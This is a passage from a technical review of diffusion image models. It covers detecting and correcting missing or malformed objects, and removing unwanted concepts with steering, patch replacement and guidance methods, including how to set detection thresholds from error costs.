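Baek and colleagues describe the intervention as a form of intentional hallucination, because it makes the omission register as worse than it is. It works like a thermostat, where cooling the sensor makes the heating run longer and the room get warmer, while warming the sensor keeps the heating off.

The results fit this comparison. Pushing the activations toward "missing" made the object more likely to appear, and the probes' average probability that it was present rose from 0.29 to 0.66 by the end of the intervention. Pushing them toward "present" made objects disappear. The method also sometimes produced extra copies of an object, just as cooling a thermostat's sensor too much would overheat the room.

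But the signal is false for only part of the run. Every object is missing at the first step, so the intervention initially exaggerates a true signal. The signal becomes false once the object is visible, which happened at the fourth or fifth step in the run with the car and the book. On two-object prompts, intervening for only the first five steps raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88, and continuing to step 15 raised it to 0.92. Intervening only in the middle steps gave 0.83. Most of the benefit seems to come from amplifying a correct signal early, while the layout can still change.

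The mechanism may also be simpler than a thermostat, in that no part of the network would need to compare the request with the picture. Adding θ to a word's key changes its match with a patch's query q by an amount proportional to q · θ. If most patches' queries point partly along θ, the word will receive more attention and its object will be more likely to appear.

On either account, an activation can be useful to the network even when it is wrong about the image, so an improved image isn't evidence that the activation behind it was correct. A system that strengthens the omission signal also can't use the same activations as an unbiased measure of what is missing, because it has altered them.

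### Stopping a failing run early

A system can also decide whether to finish a run, rather than altering it. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this called HEaD+. If HEaD+ predicts that any requested object will be missing, the system abandons the run and starts again from different noise.

Restarting is worthwhile because the starting noise strongly affects whether all the objects appear. On prompts with four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all four in only 30.6% of images, but at least one of 11 seeds worked for 79.9% of the prompts. If every seed had a 30.6% chance of working on every prompt, that share would be about 98%, so some prompts must be much harder than others.

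For each object, HEaD+ combines three inputs at a chosen step: the predicted clean image, the cross-attention map for the object's word, and an embedding of its name. Betti and colleagues trained it on about 45,000 images from 4,100 prompts, labelled by an object detector. They split the data by prompt, so none of the test prompts appeared in training.

| Step, of 50 | Missing objects flagged | Present objects passed | Complete four-object images passed | Time saved in simulation |
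|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 90.2% | 66% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 93.6% | 77% | 30.0% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 93.4% | 76% | 14.2% |

The fourth column can be calculated from the third if the errors are independent. A complete image passes only if the detector passes all four objects, and 0.902⁴ is about 0.66. At step 5, the program would therefore abandon about a third of the runs that were going to succeed. The early check still saves the most time because each abandoned run has used only five steps.

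The time savings come from a simulation with two questionable assumptions. When an image fails, the simulation treats all its objects as missing, which gives the detector four chances to detect a failure that may involve only one object. It also counts all 50 steps for a wrongly abandoned run, which understates the savings. If each failed image lacks one object and only the steps used are counted for each abandoned run, the saving at step 5 is about 23%.

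HEaD+ relied much more on the predicted clean image than on the attention maps. At step 25, removing the attention maps lowered the share of missing objects it flagged from 77.0% to 74.8%, while removing the predicted image lowered it to 62.4%. As with the FLUX probes, the image so far is a good predictor of missing objects.

The detector also worked on models it was not trained on. In tests with five requested objects and up to five restarts, the share of images containing at least four of the objects rose from 11.7% to 19.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.8% to 51.7% in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Some of this improvement comes from the extra attempts, which take more computation than a single run.

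### Malformed objects as blends

An object detector is less useful for catching a malformed hand than a missing one, because there is still a hand to detect. Researchers had already tried to explain and fix malformed hands. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) then proposed, in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, that such errors are blends of different kinds of valid image. *Mode interpolation* means generating something that lies between two *modes*, or clusters of similar training examples, where there is no training data.

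In the one-pixel example, the best prediction is tanh(y/σ²), which jumps almost vertically from −1 to +1 when the noise is low. At σ = 0.1 and y = 0.05, it is almost exactly 1. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions. If a network's slope near zero were 5 instead of the correct 100, it would predict 0.25 for the same input. If that were the last step, the finished pixel would be 0.25, which is neither book nor background.

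Aithal and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell in the empty gaps between neighbouring clusters. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate of the score with the exact score, no numbers fell in the gaps, so the network's smoothing of the score was responsible. Numbers in the gaps were rarer when the clusters were further apart and when the model had more training examples.

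They then trained a model on simple drawings that never contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the drawings it generated did. When they used t-SNE to plot activations from the narrowest layer of the U-Net, drawings with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. This is suggestive but weak evidence about the network's representation, since t-SNE preserves neighbours better than it preserves larger distances.

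### The filter based on changing predictions

If an image is stuck between two modes, small changes in the noisy input can move the predicted clean image a long way. Aithal and colleagues therefore measured how much that prediction x̂₀ varied over a window of n steps:

variation = (1/n) Σ (x̂₀ at step i − average x̂₀ over the window)²

Discarding the images with the most variation removed 95% of the errors among the simple drawings and kept 95% of the correct images. A model trained on photographs of hands generated 128 hands that were labelled, 40 as malformed and 88 as correct. Here the same method removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the correct ones, so it discarded about 32 malformed hands and 17 correct ones.

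The filter did much worse when another group tried it. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) discarded the 10% of hands with the most variation and removed 9.2% of the errors, about as many as discarding at random would. On the same kind of drawings that Aithal and colleagues used, discarding 10% removed 17.6% of the errors. The original figures imply that discarding about that many should have removed 95%.

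The two groups used different networks and samplers. The second group's hand tests also used runs of 25 steps, which leave few predictions to compare. Even so, the gap is too large for anyone to rely on the filter without testing it on their own model.

Triaridis and colleagues also note that the blending explanation fits only some malformed hands. A hand with two thumbs fits it well because it looks like a mixture of the backs of a left and a right hand, but a hand with five fingers and no thumb doesn't correspond to a blend of the categories in their data. They add that many blends are desirable, since a skin tone between two in the training data is valid.

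### Instability and extra dimensions

Sobieski and colleagues looked for instability across neighbouring runs instead of across the steps of a single run. To measure what they call *local instability*, they added small random changes to the starting noise, generated 32 images and measured how much the images varied. The test is slow because it takes 32 complete runs to judge one image.

They traced the instability to *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which an image can vary while remaining among those that the model can produce. If all valid images lay along a line in a two-dimensional space, the dimension would be 1. Add a little noise to a point on that line, and a denoiser can identify the part of the noise that moved it off the line. It can't identify the part along the line, because the shifted point would also be valid. With standard noise, each such direction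 adds 1 to the average squared error, so at small t

local intrinsic dimension ≈ average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

This is the ordinary training loss, measured for one image. Sobieski and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the model has added invalid variation, such as in the number of fingers on a hand.

On the 128 generated hands, all three measures separated correct hands from malformed ones. Local intrinsic dimension did best, and local instability was slightly better than the variation filter. The researchers compared the measures at the timesteps that worked best on these same images, so results on new images would probably be worse.

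The measures were much weaker elsewhere. On generated human faces, a randomly chosen malformed face had a higher intrinsic dimension than a randomly chosen correct one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 57% for animal faces and 61% for simple shapes. The measures also worked best at low noise levels, such as t = 0.05 for hands, so they detect malformed objects later in generation than a check at step 5 of 50.

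### Correcting the image during the run

Sobieski and colleagues also propose a correction, *Intrinsic Quenching*. Within a short range of low noise levels, it moves the image in the direction that most quickly lowers its estimated dimension. It skips images whose estimate is below a cut-off chosen using other generated images.

In their main test on hands, this reduced the share with visible errors from 29.3% to 9.0%. The two annotators placed its images among the best in 68% of cases, compared with 40% for unmodified sampling. They didn't know which method had produced each image, but each method's images always appeared in the same position, so they could have learned to favour one position.

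The improvement was smaller on faces, from 8.2% to 4.2% for people and from 6.9% to 5.9% for animals. On 64 images from Stable Diffusion XL, the error rate fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, but no single setting worked for every kind of image. A high dimension may reflect an extra finger or an elaborate background behind a normal hand.

Other corrections have not held up well in comparisons. *RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looks for points around which the denoiser's estimated direction changes sharply, and takes a more cautious step there. It reports detecting over 70% of malformed images and correcting over 25%. When Sobieski and colleagues tested two versions on hands, the error rates were 25.8% and 29.7%, close to the 29.3% without correction. The guidance method of Triaridis and colleagues cut hand errors by 45% in their own paper, but the error rate with it was 29.7% in this comparison.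 Intrinsic Quenching has a much larger effect, but it also needs independent testing.

### Sampling choices and wrong counts

A finger count is easier to check than general anatomy. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, trained models on images with known counts, including 5,050 photographs of hands with five visible fingers. They used a classifier to set aside blurred or badly distorted hands and a detector to count the fingers on the rest.

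They then varied the *solver*, the rule that turns the denoiser's estimates into the next image. A second-order solver calculates each step more accurately than a first-order one. The last row is for a method that takes 1,000 steps and adds fresh noise along the way.

| Solver | Steps | Wrong finger count | Too distorted to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
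| First-order | 100 | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Second-order | 25 | 14.5% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Second-order | 50 | 16.0% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Fresh noise at each step | 1,000 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that more steps and better solvers can increase counting errors in hands. Much of that increase may occur because better sampling makes more hands clear enough to count, so more wrong counts become visible. The last column, calculated from their results, shows that going from 25 to 100 first-order steps raised the error rate among countable hands by only half a percentage point.

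More accurate sampling reduced counting errors on simple shapes and rendered objects, but it didn't fix the count. The 1,000-step method did clearly better on hands, but it both takes many more steps and adds fresh noise, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Fresh noise could plausibly give an image stuck between two modes more chances to reach one.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, can also miss these errors. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. FID closely tracked the rate of distorted hands but not the rate of wrong counts. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate an outline mask along with each hand, the rate of wrong counts at 100 first-order steps fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, but FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7.

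### A named object or a general warning

An omission probe is tied to a word, so a system can act on the specific object that is missing, but variation and intrinsic dimension each give only one number for the whole image. Sobieski and colleagues partly located the problem by mapping which pixels most affected the estimated dimension. At some noise levels those pixels lay around the malformed fingers, though the map didn't show that the error was an extra finger.

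Each method is also likely to miss the errors the other catches. A picture of a car without the requested book is still an ordinary picture of a car, so there is no reason to expect the denoiser's predictions to be unstable. A six-fingered hand does contain fingers, so a probe for "finger" would correctly detect them. Using both methods would catch more errors, but would also produce the false alarms of both.

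### Testing whether a sixth finger begins as a spurious activation

None of these studies of malformed objects measured a "finger" direction during image generation, so they leave open whether a sixth finger starts with a spurious "finger" activation. The closest evidence they offer is the plot of two-square drawings by Aithal and colleagues.

An extra finger could arise in at least two ways. In the first, a "finger" direction scores high in a gap between fingers, and later steps draw a finger there. In the second, the network has not settled on one of two valid hand positions that would put a finger in different places, and later steps sharpen both fingers. Moderate "finger" scores in both places would then be reasonable guesses, and the error would be the failure to drop one of them.

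Researchers could start with finished images that contain an extra finger and trace the "finger" scores at that finger's patches back through the run. A high score before any finger is visible would fit the first possibility, and moderate scores in two competing places would fit the second. An early score alone wouldn't show that the activation was spurious, because early activations can help produce the finger.

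Researchers could check the scores more reliably against real photographs. They could add noise to a photograph of a five-fingered hand, let the model restore it, and repeat this with many different draws of noise. A high "finger" score in a gap between the fingers would be wrong because the original photograph shows no finger there. How often the error recurred across draws would help to show whether it came from chance or from a fault in the network or the concept direction.

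The last step would be to remove the spurious activation at that patch. If this restored a normal hand, and removing equally strong activations elsewhere did not, the spurious activation would have helped cause the sixth finger. If the finger still appeared, the researchers would need to remove other "finger" latents at the same patch before ruling out a causal role, because one of them might have compensated.

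## Acting on a detection when some detections are false

Companies that run image generators often have to stop them from drawing certain things, such as nudity, a copyrighted character or a living artist's style. One way is to detect the concept in the model's activations and suppress it during generation. A false detection then causes the system to alter an image that needed no change.

### Subtracting a direction wherever its score is positive

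A method called CASteer uses a very simple rule. At every image patch, in every cross-attention layer and at every step, it replaces the activation z with

z′ = z − β max(z · v, 0) v

Here v is the unit vector in the direction of the unwanted concept, and β, often 2, sets the strength. The cut-off is zero, so any positive score triggers a change.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer has a "dog" direction of (1, 0), which the system should remove, and a "wolf" direction of (0.6, 0.8), which it should keep. A patch showing a wolf has the activation (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.6 on "dog". With β = 2, the rule turns the activation into (−0.6, 0.8). The patch's "wolf" score falls from 1 to 0.28, although the image contains no dog.

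*RASteer* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. When used to remove the character Sonic, the rule triggered on 65% of the activations from Snoopy, a character it should have kept, and missed 21% of Sonic's own. In the images, Snoopy became an ordinary dog.

### Taking out the shared part

RASteer changes the direction before applying the same rule. It finds a direction for each concept on a list of concepts to keep, then projects the unwanted direction onto the space those directions span. Subtracting the whole projection protects the listed concepts but may leave too little of the direction to remove the target. RASteer therefore subtracts only a fraction 1 − o of the projection, where the overlap o is the projection's squared length. It does this separately for each layer and step.

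In the example, o = 0.6² = 0.36, so RASteer subtracts 64% of the shared part. After rescaling the direction to length one and applying the rule with β = 2, the scores are:

| Direction used | "Dog" score of a dog patch | "Wolf" score of a wolf patch |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the image | 1 | 1 |
| Original direction | −1 | 0.28 |
| All of the shared part removed | −0.28 | 1 |
| RASteer | −0.73 | 0.86 |

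RASteer's formula protects a related concept least when the overlap is highest, which is when that concept is most at risk. At an overlap of 0.9, it removes only a tenth of the shared part.

In this example, protecting the wolf weakens the removal of the dog, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the adjusted direction improved both removal and preservation. When Wu and colleagues used it to remove Snoopy, a classifier still recognised him in 10.8% of images, compared with 25.4% for the original direction. Images of Mickey Mouse, which the removal was meant to leave unchanged, also stayed closer to the unmodified model's, with an FID of 82 instead of 171. The original direction probably contained features common to many cartoon characters, which made it a poor detector of Snoopy specifically.

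The evidence for scaling by the overlap is weaker. Removing all of the shared part protected other concepts better than RASteer did. It also cut recognition of Van Gogh's style to 11.2%, compared with 32.9% for RASteer, although its images were closer to Van Gogh's style on two other measures. RASteer also still caused some damage. When the researchers removed Rembrandt's style, the FID for Van Gogh's was 184, down from 310.

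On prompts that tend to produce nudity, RASteer reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 612 to 13, and CASteer reduced it to 24. But bellies, armpits and feet made up 326 of the original 612. Removing a bare belly from a beach photograph could be a false alarm, but it would count as a success on this measure.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) applies a similar correction to the value vectors in cross-attention. It too attributes much of the damage to treating a concept's identity and the visual structure it shares with other concepts as one signal.

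### Replacing patches instead of steering them

SAE latents can locate a concept and still be poor tools for removing it. SAE methods, such as Cywiński and Deja's, typically suppress a latent by multiplying its activation by a large negative number. But an SAE latent is never negative in normal use, so the decoder receives values that did not occur in training. Cassano and colleagues found that, with a typical multiplier, 27.6% of the resulting activation values lay outside their original range. A vision-language model detected visible artefacts in 57% of the images, compared with 2% when nothing was removed.

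Their alternative uses the SAE only as a detector. The program replaces each flagged patch's activation with that of a randomly chosen unflagged patch from the same image. With the same SAE, artefacts fell from 57% to 16.3%. In a test with another SAE, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of steered images and 10.0% of images with replaced patches.

Cassano and colleagues tested removal on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. Its score averages how often the unwanted object disappears, how often other objects remain recognisable, and how often styles remain recognisable. Patch replacement scored 95.33%, 3.82 points above the best earlier SAE method, SAEmnesia. Part of that gain comes from using a different SAE, since replacement with SAEmnesia's own SAE scored 93.45%, a gain of 1.94 points. SalUn, which edits the model's weights and uses no SAE, had already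 reached 94.28%.

Replacement depends heavily on the detector, and a more accurate one largely avoided the choice between missing the object and spoiling the rest of the picture. With one SAE, widening the mask by one patch removed far more objects but lowered recognition of other objects from 95.6% to 81.1%, and of styles from 98.0% to 86.6%. With an SAE trained on labelled concepts, the narrow mask already removed 93.3% of the objects, and widening it did not cause similar drops in recognition.

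The method still failed in some cases. Artefacts hardly declined for dogs (56.9% to 52.9%) and did not decline at all for humans. In SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, artefacts fell from 61% to 8%, but the method removed the object in only 14.4% of cases. Many images had no artefacts because the method had left the object in place.

### Scaling the correction to the evidence

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, detect the concept from the denoiser's noise estimates, without using a concept direction. At each step they run the denoiser with the user's prompt, with no prompt, and with a prompt naming the unwanted concept. Call the three estimates ε_user, ε_none and ε_bad. The evidence at that step is proportional to

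‖ε_user − ε_none‖² − ‖ε_user − ε_bad‖²

This estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the image is under the unwanted prompt than under no prompt. If ε_none is 0 and ε_bad is 1, an ε_user of 0.8 gives 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6, and an ε_user of 0.2 gives −0.6. The full presence score S adds up the evidence from earlier steps and gives extra weight to the current predicted clean image.

If S is at or below a threshold τ, the method changes nothing. Above it, the new noise estimate is

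ε_new = ε_user − λ · (S − τ) / (k‖ε_bad − ε_none‖²) · (ε_bad − ε_none)

The constant k is the weight on the current prediction. With λ = 1, the correction is the smallest change that brings the score down to τ, though Choi and colleagues used λ = 1.8 for stronger removal. At their threshold of 30, a score of 60 leads to a correction 15 times as strong as a score of 32 does, other things being equal.

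On one set of prompts designed to evade safety measures, the adaptive method reduced the share of images with nudity from 85.4% to 2.6%. Pushing away from the unwanted prompt with a fixed strength reduced it only to 33.8%. The adaptive method also changed images from ordinary captions less, with an FID of 36.1 compared with 51.7 for the fixed strength. On another set of attacks, however, 16.4% succeeded against it, compared with 13.9% against a rival adaptive method.

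The presence score correlated well with a nudity detector's score, but that comparison mixed attack prompts with harmless captions. Telling nudity from swimwear would be a harder test. The score also depends on the words developers use to describe the unwanted concept. Choi and colleagues caution that it measures the concept's presence, not whether the image is harmful.

### What one false detection changes

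A false detection does less harm when weak detections lead to weak corrections. Under CASteer's rule, a false score of 0.05 changes the activation by only 0.1. The damage comes from many such small changes, because many harmless patches have positive scores.

With SAE steering, even a weak false activation can produce a large change. Cywiński and Deja's method multiplies a flagged activation by γ and by the latent's average activation when the concept is present. Suppose the concept is "dog", γ is −10, and that average is 0.5. A false activation of 0.1 then becomes −0.5, a change of 0.6, which is larger than the latent's average activation when a dog is present.

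| Method | Correction for a barely positive detection | Area affected | Likely damage when it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer and RASteer | Very small | One patch | Many small changes to related concepts |
| SAE steering | Can exceed the latent's normal activation | One patch | Unnatural activations and visible artefacts |
| Patch replacement | Full replacement | One patch, or nine with the wider mask | None on a plain lawn, but perhaps a lost eye on a cat |
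| Concept Removal Guidance | Very small | The whole image | A slight change to composition or style |

Patch replacement treats a detection just above its threshold the same as a very strong one, so it benefits most from a precise threshold. If the detector flags every patch, there are no unflagged patches to copy, and the program fills the layer with random noise.

### The argument that overlap limits every method

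Better directions and gentler corrections may not prevent all damage. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) that some damage is unavoidable when the network represents two concepts in overlapping regions.

The researchers average a layer's activations over the image, which gives one point for each prompt. A concept's region consists of the points from prompts whose images contain it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that also lies in other concepts' regions, after all the regions are slightly enlarged. To estimate κ, they took 50 points for each concept and counted how many of the target's points lay close to a point from a related concept.

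The theorem needs three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The probability that a concept appears changes by at most L for each unit of change in the activations.
- **Displacement.** Successful removal shifts every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance.
- **Proportion.** At least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts land in the overlap.

A method that keeps the target's probability of appearing to at most q for any prompt must shift the activations for other concepts by at least κ(1 − q)/L on average. Perfect removal with no effect on other concepts is therefore impossible whenever κ is above zero. With q = 0.05 and the measured value L = 0.174, the minimum average shift is about 4.9 units for dogs (κ = 0.89) and 1.5 for castles (κ = 0.27).

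The third assumption is hard to accept because κ is a share of the *target's* region, whereas the theorem requires a share of the prompts for all the other concepts. If only 5 of 64 other concepts overlapped with "dog", at most 5/64 of the prompts, or about 8%, could land in the overlap, even if those five concepts covered 89% of the dog region. The assumption is more plausible for an average over close neighbours alone. Even then, the theorem limits changes in activations, and those changes may not be visible in the image.

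The measurements are useful even without the theorem. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised related concepts after a concept was removed, as a percentage of the rate before removal. STEREO is an aggressive method that retrains the model's weights, and ESD is a gentler one.

| Removed concept | Estimated κ | Related concepts kept, STEREO | Related concepts kept, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
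| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.0% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 25.1% | 81.3% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 23.2% | 79.2% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 26.6% | 82.4% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 19.2% | 78.1% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 58.0% |
| Car | 0.83 | 16.0% | 73.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 93.5% |

STEREO did more damage where the overlap was greater, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across the ten concepts. ESD showed no clear pattern. It kept the most for dogs, where κ is highest, but it also left a recognisable dog in 25% of images whose prompts asked for one.

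Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on five of the concepts. On average, no method removed the target from more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of the related concepts. Castle and snake were the only individual concepts for which any method did both.

However, much of the measured damage may be correct behaviour. The "related concepts" for dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and a model that can no longer draw dogs should fail on all five. For eight of the ten targets, most of the related concepts were kinds of the target itself.

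### A flaw in the detector or a fact about the model

RASteer provides the best evidence that the detector is at fault. It changed only the direction, not the network's weights, yet it removed Snoopy more thoroughly and did less damage to Mickey Mouse. Some of the original overlap must therefore have come from how researchers estimated the direction. The estimate of κ also depends on the step and layer. For castle, it was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 at step 25, and at step 25 it ranged from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. Averaging over the image may create further overlap, since two concepts can have similar averages even if their individual patches differ.

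The trade-off also appears in methods that retrain the weights without using any concept direction, so a bad direction can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found that removing all of the shared part could leave Snoopy recognisable, which suggests that the network draws him partly with features he shares with other characters. The damage also occurs in FLUX, a newer model, where ESD preserved only 36–41% of the related concepts for three targets but at least 95% of unrelated ones, although the researchers could not measure κ there.

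Each explanation probably accounts for part of the overlap. To separate the two, researchers can fit a new direction using wolves among the non-dog examples, then test it at several layers and steps. Any false "dog" scores on wolves that then disappear came from a flaw in the detector. If false scores persist for every direction and layer, the network probably represents dogs and wolves with much the same features. Labradors are dogs, so no detector should remove the overlap between "labrador" and "dog".

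### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whatever causes the false detections, someone has to decide how many to accept. If p is the probability that the concept is present, acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should act whenever p, the probability that the detection is correct, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold rises to 25% if a miss is only three times as harmful.

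This version of the rule needs calibrated probabilities, which activation scores often don't provide. Error rates measured on labelled images are enough to compare cut-offs. Take the earlier detector for a concept found in 200 of 10,000 images, and count the cost of one false alarm as 1:

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 3 | 550 | 289 |
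| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 890 | 1,649 |

The lower cut-off prevents 60 more misses but causes 441 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 7.4 times (441/60) as bad as a false alarm.

The right cut-off also depends on what the system does after a detection. Suppose we rate the harm of a miss at 20. If a false alarm ruins the image, with a harm of 5, a miss is only four times as harmful, and the higher cut-off is better. If a false alarm changes the image slightly, with a harm of 0.5, a miss is 40 times as harmful, and the lower cut-off is better. A slight change may also fail to remove the concept, so "misses" should include images in which the system detected the concept but did not remove it.

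Choi and colleagues report how these two kinds of error change with the threshold τ:

| Threshold τ | Attacks that succeeded | Change to ordinary images (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 52.1 |
| 15 | 13.4% | 42.5 |
| 30 | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| 45 | 21.4% | 31.2 |

Lowering τ from 45 to 0 stops another 135 of every 1,000 attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests include 999,000 ordinary prompts, and the lower threshold stops 135 more attacks, or one for every 7,400 ordinary prompts. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than the total extra damage to 7,400 ordinary images. FID can't measure the damage to each image because it compares whole sets of images. The operator would need people to compare ordinary images made at both thresholds and judge how much worse the altered ones are.
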